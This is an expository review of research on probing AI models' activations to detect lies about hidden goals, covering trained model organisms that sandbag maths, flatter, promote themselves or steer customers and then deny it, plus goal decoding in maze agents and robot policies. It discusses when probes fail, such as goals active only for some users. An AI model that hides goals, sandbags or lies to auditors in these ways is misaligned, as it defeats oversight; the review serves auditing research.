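Cooney and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a new one called Did-You-Lie. To train the new probe, they told a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked the model whether it had lied and read the activation at its "yes" or "no". Another detector uses no activations and is based on unusual patterns in the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, asked after its answer. The table gives median scores for the Qwen models when prompted to lie and for the organisms made from them.

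| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues used a separate set of prompted lies to choose each probe's layer and type. The candidate types included a small neural network, so some of these scores may come from nonlinear probes.

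The probes rank answers better than their balanced accuracies suggest. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time. But most lies still score below the threshold, which is set so that 99% of ordinary chat responses fall below it. A detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52, even if it ranks answers well. A lower threshold could improve the balanced accuracy, but it would not reverse the drop in AUROC.

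The two probes seem to have lost accuracy for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the prompts they had used to make the gender organisms. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of only 0.68 on the resulting denials, so it detected this kind of lie poorly even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that its lower scores on the trained gender organisms came from the fine-tuning.

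A language model that read the organisms' reasoning and judged whether they had lied had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test favoured this method because it included only lies that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues call the problem circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some method can detect.

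### Training on falsehoods that the context exposes

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on seven of the same organisms. They distinguish two kinds of falsehood that a model tells knowingly. A contextual falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, as when an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says it was accurate. Recognising an introspective falsehood requires knowledge of the particular model. For example, "I have no hidden goal" is an introspective falsehood from a model that knows it has one, but is honest from a model without one.

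Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, because the label can be determined from the transcript alone and the same examples work for every model. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, half of them containing a falsehood. In many of them, an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and then an honest or deceptive reply. A probe can't succeed on these by detecting the word "yes", because whether "yes" is true depends on the earlier answer.

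They trained four kinds of probe, only one of which is based on linear probes. That one fits a separate logistic regression on the last token of the reply at each of six layers, then averages the results of the regressions that fit well enough. The axial probe, which produced their main figures for hidden goals, is a small transformer that reads all six layers and every token of the last question and reply.

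They first tried the probes on two other kinds of introspective falsehood. They asked models developed in China about politically sensitive subjects, and all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. They also gave models multiple-choice questions with a false hint about the answer key. If a model abandoned the answer it had given ten times out of ten without the hint, and then claimed that it would have given the new answer even without the hint, they counted the claim as a lie. The type of probe mattered more in this test. With thresholds set at a 5% false alarm rate on training-type data, the axial probe caught between 53% and 97% of lies in all but the two weakest models, while the linear probe never caught more than 42% once the reasoning was removed.

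### Denials of a hidden goal

For the hidden-goal tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven organisms based on Qwen 3.6 27B and built an eighth. They asked each organism about its own goal and about goals that only the others had. They counted an organism's denial of its own goal as a lie if its reasoning showed that goal, and counted its denial of another organism's goal as honest.

They then removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?". The probe scored the transcript once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and they used the difference between the scores. This cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as the topic of the conversation. They trained each probe on the activations of the organism it was tested on, so the results don't show whether a probe transfers between models.

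| Hidden trait | Linear probe, AUROC | Axial probe, AUROC | Lies the axial probe catches at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 42% |
| Makes up citations on AI safety | 0.89 | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 48% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 25% |
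| Underperforms on maths in English | 0.62 | 0.63 | 5% |
| Steers customers to one cloud provider | 1.00 | 1.00 | 94% |

The axial probe's AUROC is between 0.90 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the maths organism. The median is 0.91 for the axial probe and 0.90 for the linear probe, so these results don't depend on a non-linear probe. The probes transfer impressively, given that they were trained almost entirely on falsehoods that anyone could find by reading the transcript.

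The last column shows that the axial probe catches a median of only 40% of the lies at a false alarm rate of 2%. On the organism that promotes itself, the probe has an AUROC of 0.90 but catches only 17% of the lies, less than on either gender organism.

A much simpler method worked about as well. After asking "Did you respond truthfully?", Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the model's own probabilities for the two replies and used

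log P(No) − log P(Yes)

as the score. A model can answer "Yes" every time and still be less confident after a lie, which is enough for a good ranking. The median AUROC of this self-report was 0.913, slightly above the axial probe's 0.908. It did much better on the gender organisms (0.97 and 0.96) and somewhat better on the maths organism (0.72). A probe might still be useful if a model had also learned to answer this follow-up question deceptively, but on these organisms it adds little to asking the model and looking at its probabilities.

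### Comparing the two studies

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the axial probe with Did-You-Lie more directly, without the follow-up question. They read some of the older probe's scores from a graph, so those are approximate.

| Probe | AuditBench-style organisms (the first four traits above) | Gender organisms | Maths organism | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
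| Axial | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Linear, one layer | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

The linear probes used the new training data, and the ranges cover four layers. At the best layer, their median is 0.86, so switching from a linear to an axial probe explains roughly half of the 0.19 gap between the first two medians. At the worst layer, the switch explains the whole gap. Everything else, including the much larger training set, explains at most about 0.11 of the gap.

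Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in setup rather than in the probes. In this comparison, the axial probe read the denial with the organism's reasoning still in the context. That reasoning stated the hidden trait, so the denial contradicted something in the transcript, much as in the training data. Did-You-Lie's scores also average over organisms built on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the Qwen 3.6 organisms, in which the gender belief had carried over to new tasks more often.

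How much worse the linear probe performs also depends on how researchers use it. It came within 0.01 of the axial probe's median when they removed the reasoning, added the follow-up question and averaged the layers. Choosing the question and layers carefully may therefore provide much of the benefit of a more complicated probe.

### The maths organism

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe fails on the maths organism because the organism doesn't necessarily believe, at that moment, that it underperforms. They note that in its reasoning it tends to write "I am trained to" do something, whereas a gender organism writes that it knows the user's gender.

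An activation oracle is a version of the language model trained to answer questions about activations without seeing the text behind them. When asked whether the assistant had responded truthfully, the oracle had its lowest AUROC, 0.80, on the maths organism and caught only 6% of that organism's lies at a 2% false alarm rate. The probe and the oracle, two quite different methods, therefore both had trouble with the same organism. The oracle still ranked the organism's denials much better than the probe did, so the activations contained some information that the probe missed.

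For the second, they placed an example of the hidden behaviour before the question about the goal. For instance, the maths organism answered a maths problem in its usual way, and they then asked it whether it underperformed. The axial probe's AUROC for this organism rose from 0.63 to 0.93. It also rose for the other seven organisms, for example from 0.81 to 0.93 for the one that assumes the user is a woman.

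Hollinsworth and colleagues added the example to make the model believe that it has the goal. But the example also puts evidence against the denial into the transcript, and the probe was trained on transcripts of that kind. A capable model may notice that its last answer contains a mistake. The higher score could then mean that the probe works when the transcript contains evidence against a false statement, as it did in training. That would leave open whether the probe can detect what the model knows about itself.

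The explanation also fits badly with the earlier check on beliefs. The maths organisms had done best on that check, reasoning about underperforming on 94% of new questions, and every denial in the test followed reasoning that mentioned the hidden behaviour. Either such reasoning is poor evidence of belief, or the organism believes its reasoning and the probe fails to detect this. If researchers can attribute any probe failure to a missing belief, no result will count against the probe. They need a test of belief that depends on neither the probe nor the reasoning, and the translation tasks come closest to one.

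### One model with two kinds of customer

The model organism that Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves treats enterprise customers and free users differently. If the prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers them towards Bird Labs, an invented cloud provider, when they ask about renting computer chips, and denies doing so. If the prompt says the user is on the free tier, it behaves like the original model, because training penalised any departure from the original's answers.

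For enterprise customers, the axial probe separated lies from honest denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. Two organisms gave the same denial of this goal, which was a lie from one and honest from the other, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, so the difference can't come from the words. For free users, the AUROC was 0.75, and at the enterprise threshold the probe flagged only 2% of denials of the Bird Labs goal.

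Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona may not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe should not flag the denials. The persona doesn't pursue the goal either, so it would be odd to call its denials lies. But the AUROC of 0.75 is still well above chance, so either some knowledge of the goal remains or questions about Bird Labs raise the score for another reason. Comparing the free-tier scores with the original Qwen model's scores on the same questions would help distinguish these two explanations.

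Even with a perfect lie detector, an auditor who talks to the model only as a free user would miss a goal it pursues with paying customers. Developers would have to probe the model in the situations where the goal is active, and they may not know what those situations are. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using such probes to audit a model before release.

### What a false denial reveals about a goal

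These probes measure whether a model believes that its own denial is false. The test works the same way for the gender organisms as for the organism that promotes Bird Labs, even though assuming that the user is a woman is a belief rather than a goal. The training labels record whether a statement is false, not what a model pursues. The probe therefore has no direction for promoting Bird Labs, and finding that a denial is false doesn't locate the goal in the activations.

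A model's belief about its own goal can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it, even if it were honest. The model would deny the goal sincerely, so even a perfect lie detector would miss it. The opposite error is also possible, since Llama 3.3 70B admitted to traits that nobody had trained into it. A lie about a goal also doesn't show that the goal is more than a pattern of behaviour, because a model could know about its own patterns and lie about them.

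Finally, the probe can catch a model lying about its goal only if someone asks about that goal. The researchers knew each organism's goal and wrote questions about it, whereas an auditor would have to guess. Suppose an auditor asks about 1,000 possible goals, of which the model has one, and the probe performs at the median level above, catching 40% of lies with 2% false alarms. It would flag about 20 goals that the model doesn't have, and would more likely than not miss the one it does. Asking about each goal in several ways could improve these odds, but it wouldn't reveal a goal that isn't on the list.

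## Reading targets from navigation agents and robot policies

In a maze or on a tabletop, an agent's target has a location or a name. Researchers can therefore compare the target they decode from the agent's activations with where the agent goes, without relying on its own account of its goals. These comparisons show that a target can be easy to decode even when the agent is heading somewhere else.

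### Cheese and corners

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks by trial and error to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse still moved through the mazes competently but went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Placing the cheese anywhere within a region near the corner during training reduced the problem, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

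Even a visible target can be ambiguous. In another version, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. A probe labelled "yellow line" would have fitted the training data without showing whether the agent was following colour or shape.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a maze network from this earlier work, trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5 × 5 corner region. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. They predicted its choice from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line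 distance from the decision square to the cheese. These predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance improved the predictions even after they controlled for the number of steps, so nearby cheese seems to attract the agent even when walls make the route long.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The three distances leave more than half of the simple guess's errors unexplained, so they are far from fully explaining when the network pursues each goal. A single goal in which both places have value, each discounted by its distance, could also produce such a pattern. So the number of goals the network has depends partly on how one describes its behaviour, as a goal reductionist would expect.

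About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the area of the maze. By looking at these grids, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

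Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. To measure this control, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a chosen square:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average probability per move was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a detour about 1.3% of the time. Placing real cheese on the square gave higher probabilities than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

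Mini and colleagues call the channels a representation of the goal, but the edit seems to change where the network locates the cheese rather than whether it pursues the cheese. In one of their example mazes, a channel marks the cheese although the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. A probe on these channels could locate the cheese correctly and still be wrong about where the agent is going. Predicting the agent's destination would also require finding what determines whether it goes to the cheese or the corner.

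### A map inside a language-model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a maze typed out as text, with letters for the agent and the goal, and asked it to reason and then choose one move. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells.

Their main probes read layer 15 at the last three tokens before the model starts reasoning. For each cell, a probe receives the activation and the cell's coordinates and predicts whether the cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small neural network labeled about 70% of cells correctly, with a maximum of 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe labeled 39.1% correctly on the same grids. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

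This doesn't follow, because of how the linear probe uses the coordinates. Its preference for "goal" over "open" in cell (x, y) is

w·h + ax + by + k

where h is the activation and w, a, b and k are fixed after training. Within one grid h is the same for every cell, so this preference rises or falls steadily in any direction. If the goal lies between two open cells in a row, the preference would have to be positive in the middle and negative on both sides, which is impossible. The linear probe must therefore mislabel at least one of the three cells, however the model encodes the goal's position. Predicting the goal's row and column directly from the activation would be a fairer test.

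Linear probes did much better at predicting the length of the shortest path to the goal. The table gives the average error in steps.

| Probe | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.40 | 3.13 |
| Small neural network | 3.16 | 2.67 |

The linear probes also explained more of the variation in distance than the neural networks did, both before reasoning (42% compared with 40%) and after it (47% compared with 36%).

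On the map, the neural network's recall (the share of true cells it labeled correctly) was 83% to 99% for the goal and 72% to 100% for the agent, depending on grid size. Its precision (the share of its labels that were correct) was low for both because it also labeled neighbouring cells. For example, a probe that marks the true goal cell and eight neighbours as the goal has a recall of 100% but a precision of 11%.

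Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a coarse map, but their training method probably contributed to the result. They repeated examples of rare classes until every class was equally common, although a 15 × 15 grid has only one goal among 225 cells. This makes a probe likely to label too many cells as the goal. Taking only the most probable cell largely avoids the problem, and the results still suggest some coarseness. Exact hits became rarer as the grids grew, but even in the largest grids the chosen cell was on average less than two steps from the correct one. Separate probes for each grid size were more precise, but their recall for the agent and the goal was much lower on grids of 11 × 11 and above.

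After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of decoding the map from its activations fell from 75% to 60%, but its next move became easier to decode. A two-layer transformer trained to decode the coming moves predicted the first one correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning gave better results, though only 7.3% of their five-move predictions were entirely correct. Someone monitoring an agent's destination might therefore do better to decode it before the agent reasons.

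Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent was pursuing the goal with a faulty map. However, the agent's moves overall fit the real grid (about 87%) better than the decoded map (82.5%). A randomly blurred map would also make some mistakes look optimal, and the study doesn't compare the decoded maps with one.

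### Subgoals that the input never names

In these text grids, the letter G marks the goal. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) instead looked for targets that are not given in the input. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict the next action and observation in records of expert agents moving through a grid. Each expert visits coloured squares in a set order while avoiding walls and other colours. The records contain neither the order nor any rewards, so the network has to infer the expert's current subgoal from its movements.

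Linear probes could decode this subgoal, and the probability they gave to the correct subgoal rose during the episode as the expert's movements provided more evidence. This probability also rose with depth up to layer 4 and stayed high through the final layer. The decoded subgoal initially belongs to the expert whose record the network is continuing. It can serve as the network's own subgoal only when the network generates the actions itself.

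To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a controller for each subgoal, a matrix U that changes the activation h at one layer:

h ← h + Uh

Switching on the controllers in the right order made the network complete longer tasks, with subgoals in orders that were absent from both the network's training and the controllers' training. This also worked in a second network that controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The controllers may have added information that the network lacked, because the researchers used labelled subgoals to train them to produce the right actions. Their success on new orders, however, makes it more likely that they used skills the network already had.

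The controllers worked best in the middle layers, but probes could read the subgoal from the middle layers through the last one. A layer chosen only for its probe score could therefore be too late in the network to intervene effectively.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a second network to discover controllers without subgoal labels. When they kept the first network fixed after its original training, the second learned to switch controllers almost exactly when the subgoal changed. When they trained the two together, it usually switched only once, at the start. This result is more encouraging for unlabelled methods than the results for contrast-consistent search, but the setting is easier because each record follows one agent with one subgoal at a time. The method therefore can't find another character's goals instead.

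### Robots that follow the scene

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are built on vision-language models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learned to predict video during training. In many robot datasets, each scene always has the same target, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction.

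Jiang and colleagues therefore kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. The table shows which object the robot tried to pick up.

| Policy | Setting | Object named in the new instruction | Scene's original target |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
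| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With the original instructions, all four policies had succeeded in at least 98% of the simulated trials.

Jiang and colleagues then averaged the activations of π0.5 and GR00T over the instruction tokens and trained one linear probe to identify the object named in the current instruction and another to identify the scene. Both probes were almost perfect, so a probe could read the right object from the activations even when the robot reached for the wrong one.

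The object probe's accuracy is unsurprising, because the instruction contains the object's name. A classifier that only counted words would also be perfect, so the floor Garg proposed for truth probes would be 100% here. The scene probe is more informative. The instruction doesn't mention the scene, and each object appears in several scenes, so information about the scene must come from the images.

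Even then, high accuracy can be weak evidence of what a network has learned. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show that linear probes can also be accurate on a sufficiently wide network with random weights. In their simulation, a probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from about 100 untrained units. They suggest testing the probe on another kind of data, but very wide untrained networks did well on this test too. Another check measures how much of the variation in the activations the probed quantity explains. The untrained network scored about 0.2, and a trained one scored 0.99.

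A related analysis by Jiang and colleagues found a difference that the probes had missed. Before the policies were fine-tuned on robot tasks, the named object explained more of the variation in the main components of their activations than the scene did. After fine-tuning, the scene explained more, although both remained easy to decode. This fits the robots' behaviour, but a quantity can explain a lot of variation without influencing the action.

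The policies do respond to language. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate on the original task from 98.2% to 64.9% in this set of tasks, and from 98.0% to 11.7% in a set designed to vary the goal. Changing the instruction also changed the policies' internal action predictions, though not necessarily towards the named object.

### From decoding to control

A small example shows how an instruction can be decodable and influential without determining the action. Suppose a robot's activation has two entries. The first, i, is 1 if the instruction names the milk and −1 if it names the ketchup. The second, s, is 1 in scenes where the target was milk during training and −1 in scenes where it was ketchup. The robot picks up the milk if

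0.2i + s

is positive and the ketchup if it is negative. In training i and s always agree, so the robot always succeeds.

A probe with direction (1, 0) reads the instructed object perfectly. But when the instruction changes from milk to ketchup in a milk scene, the sum falls only from 1.2 to 0.8, and the robot still takes the milk. Varying the goal independently of its surroundings would ensure that a probe distinguishes the instruction (i) from the scene (s), but the probe's score still wouldn't show which of them the robot follows.

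An intervention can show this. Replacing s with its value from a ketchup scene changes the sum from 1.2 to −0.8, and the robot takes the ketchup. Replacing i has no such effect. But lowering i by more than 6, over three times the difference between its normal values, would also make the robot take the ketchup. A researcher who made such a large change might wrongly conclude that the robot normally follows the instruction. The single-activation edit in the maze network has this weakness, because Mini and colleagues tuned its size to get an effect. Their swaps between mazes are better evidence because they used values that the network had produced itself.

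Failed interventions are also hard to interpret, as steering with truth directions has already shown. Arghal and colleagues swapped activations between 7 × 7 grids that differed in the agent's or goal's position and required different moves. Swaps at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the layers and tokens that their probes read. Swapping all layers at once did change it, but only at the grid tokens or just before the answer. The model's move could therefore depend on the goal without depending on the probed activation, because the model can get the same information from other layers or from the grid itself.

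Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define decoding and control separately for robot policies. Suppose q is a physical quantity, such as the height of an object after the robot has moved. A linear probe exists if

q(x, u) = λ(x) · γ(u)

for every state x and possible sequence of actions u, where λ(x) is the activation and γ(u) is a probe direction that depends on the actions. Linear steering requires something else: that pushing the activation further along some direction never lowers the average q that results from the actions the policy then chooses. An activation could support accurate predictions of the height for every possible movement while the policy chose its movements on other grounds. Jeong and colleagues report that linear probing and steering both compete well with non-linear methods in a pretrained robot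 policy, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

### What the probes had to transfer to

The studies that decoded targets varied the environment much more often than the kind of target, and some of their transfer tests evaluated the agent or the controllers rather than a probe.

| Study | What they decoded | New environment | New kind of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | Location of the cheese, from channels found by inspection | Many mazes, with cheese outside the network's training region, but no trained probe | Not tested |
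| Arghal and colleagues | Map, distance and next moves | Neither a new size nor a new type of grid | Not tested |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Current subgoal | Longer tasks for the controllers, with no such test in the main probe results | New orders of the same subgoals, for the controllers only |
| Jiang and colleagues | Named object and scene | No new scenes | No new objects |

Jiang and colleagues used one averaged activation for each of 60 simulated and 36 real pairings of scene and object, so their held-out examples were presumably new pairings of scenes and objects that had each appeared separately in the probes' training data. The probes couldn't transfer to a new object because a classifier with a fixed list of objects can't output one outside it.

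A probe for the target's location doesn't have this limit. Arghal and colleagues built some grids with a key that opens nothing. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards it. They report only the agent's behaviour on these grids, but applying the map probe to them would show whether the probe marks the key as a goal when the agent goes after it.

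## How probing for a goal differs from probing for truth

Researchers can check a target decoded in a maze because they placed the cheese themselves, but they have no such check for a language model's lasting goal. Such a goal also differs from truth in ways that affect how a probe can learn it. Philosophers have set out more detailed standards for finding beliefs in language models than for finding goals, so much of this comparison extends their arguments beyond what they claim.

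### Where the labels come from

A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this is the same as predicting truth only if the labels are all correct. If some are wrong, a probe that tracks common beliefs could even score better than one that tracks the truth. The risk is small for simple statements, since anyone can look up whether Paris is in France.

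Nobody can look up a model's goal, so its label has to come from what developers trained the model to do or from how it behaves. Training design can mislead. The designers of Langosco and colleagues' mouse would have labelled its goal "cheese", but the agent went to the corner. Labels based on behaviour are wrong in exactly the cases that a goal probe is for. Suppose that 80 of 100 models have harmless goals, 10 have harmful goals and misbehave in tests, and 10 have harmful goals but pass every test. Labels based on behaviour would count 90 of them as harmless. A probe that detected every goal correctly would score only 90% on these labels, while a probe that detected whether a model passes tests would score 100%. Training would therefore favour the second probe, which misses the 10 models that have harmful goals but pass every test.

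Researchers who study lying can combine evidence from the model's instructions, its behaviour and known facts. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. Researchers who label a model's goal have no known fact to check the label against.

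Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why truth is a reasonable guide to what a model believes. They propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, which a model can meet to different degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. They defend accuracy by arguing that true beliefs help explain why a capable model succeeds. On easy questions, a researcher can therefore start by assuming the model believes the truth, just as someone interpreting an unknown language assumes its speakers are right about whether it is raining.

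Probing for goals has no equivalent starting point. Success at a task shows that a model is competent, but not what its goals are, because a scheming model that hides its real goals also succeeds. Assuming that a model has the goals its developers intended would take for granted what the probe is supposed to find out.

Truth probes and goal probes both depend on transfer from easy cases to hard ones. Researchers can only train truth probes on settled questions, so a probe may learn "true and easy to verify online" and then fail on the questions people care about. Goals also have settled cases, since few would dispute what a chess program is trying to do. But transfer is easier to check for truth, because researchers can test the probe on hard questions whose answers experts know. The nearest equivalent for goals is a model organism, whose label again comes from its training. For this reason,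 Cooney and colleagues had to check their organisms' beliefs separately.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise the deeper objection that a goal may have no exact label. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. They ask how anyone could distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with n + 1. Behaviour may not even show whether there is a goal, because if every path in a maze leads into a black hole, a mouse moving at random looks just like one trying to reach the hole. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

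But they accept that attributing goals may still be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. That seems to be enough for monitoring. An auditor doesn't need to know whether a model wants to win by two points or by three unless the difference changes what it does in a situation that matters. The objection limits how finely a probe can distinguish goals, but coarse labels can still be useful.

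### A goal that stays the same

Truth varies from one statement to the next, so a single model provides both true and false examples. A lasting goal is present in every example. If it adds a fixed vector g to each activation x, the probe's score is

w · (x + g) = w · x + w · g

The term w · g is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the AUROC within that model. Subtracting average activations, as Burns and colleagues do in contrast-consistent search, would remove g.

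The goal may not even appear in the activations, and Levinstein and Herrmann's case for beliefs helps show why. They argue that tracking the truth may help a system predict the next word, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. They are responding to critics who claim that a system trained only to predict the next word can't be tracking the truth. They add that accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some environments, and that in others it isn't worthwhile to have beliefs at all. Whether a language model has any beliefs to detect is therefore largely an empirical question.

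The argument concerns belief, but the same reasoning gives us less reason to expect a network's activations to represent a permanent goal. The investor needs to keep track of how each company is doing because this changes. If she only ever pursues profit, she doesn't need to keep track of that goal, because the way she makes decisions can favour profit without any record of it. In the same way, training could build a permanent goal into a network's weights, and the network would then not need to compute it as an activation.

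Rajcic and Søgaard looked for goals in network weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Both linear and non-linear probes performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because networks with very different weights can have the same goal, though they concede that limitations of the probes could explain the result.

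A network with two weights shows why that concession matters. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and one task requires ab = 1 while the other requires ab = −1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) solve the first task, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) solve the second. The average weights are (0, 0) for both tasks, so no linear probe on the weights can tell them apart, even though the product ab always identifies the task. Any linear network with a hidden layer has many equivalent sets of weights like these. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the task is missing from the weights, and it doesn't test activations. Sorting points into two classes is also a very limited example of a goal.

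To learn a goal from activations, a probe needs examples in which the goal differs. One way to get them is to assign different tasks to a single model, as in the robot study by Jiang and colleagues, where the label changed from ketchup to milk when the instruction did. But a model may represent a newly assigned task differently from a goal it acquired in training. This is a concern because some deception probes lost accuracy between prompted and trained lies. However, a model that serves many users needs some way to represent the current task, and training could create a lasting goal by reusing it. A probe trained on assigned tasks would then have a good chance of finding the lasting goal.

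The other source of labels is a set of models with different goals. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a study in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on the activations of models that had been trained with sparse or dense feedback. The study treated sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Each model has only one label in such a design, so any other difference between the models could explain the classifier's success.

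### Four models and two goals

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Four models come from the same base model and share its coordinates. Two try to make a sale and two try to keep the user chatting. The first entry of their activations reflects the goal, and the second reflects whether their training transcripts were formal (2) or casual (−2). The last column shows scores from a difference-of-means probe with direction (2, 4), trained only on models A and C.

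| Model | Goal | Training transcripts | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Make a sale | Formal | (1, 2) | 10 |
| B | Make a sale | Casual | (1, −2) | −6 |
| C | Keep chatting | Casual | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| D | Keep chatting | Formal | (−1, 2) | 6 |

The probe classifies new text from A and C perfectly, but its AUROC on B and D is 0 because its score depends mostly on formality. A and D are both formal and differ only in their goals, so a probe trained on them has the direction (2, 0) and classifies B and C correctly.

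Real activations have thousands of entries. If each entry were high or low at random in each model, any given entry would have a 2/2⁴ = 1/8 chance of matching the goal labels of four models, or their exact reverse. About 512 of 4,096 entries would then look like goal features. With 13 models, the chance is 2/2¹³ = 1/4,096, so about one entry would still match.

Researchers can detect these coincidences only by testing the probe on models left out of its training, and a convincing test needs quite a few such models. A researcher could shuffle the goal labels, repeat the whole test and see whether the real labels give the best result. But there are only three ways to divide four models into two pairs, so the real division would come out best by luck one time in three. Eight models allow 35 even divisions, so the chance falls to just under 3%.

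Matching models in everything but their goals would help, but it may not be fully possible. Carlsmith imagines two people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but loves the work. Carlsmith expects Bob to do the job less well, because horror and disgust would distract him. If values and abilities are linked in the same way in models, a probe could distinguish a model like Bob from one like Fred by its version of Bob's disgust or by its slower work, without detecting what either one wants.

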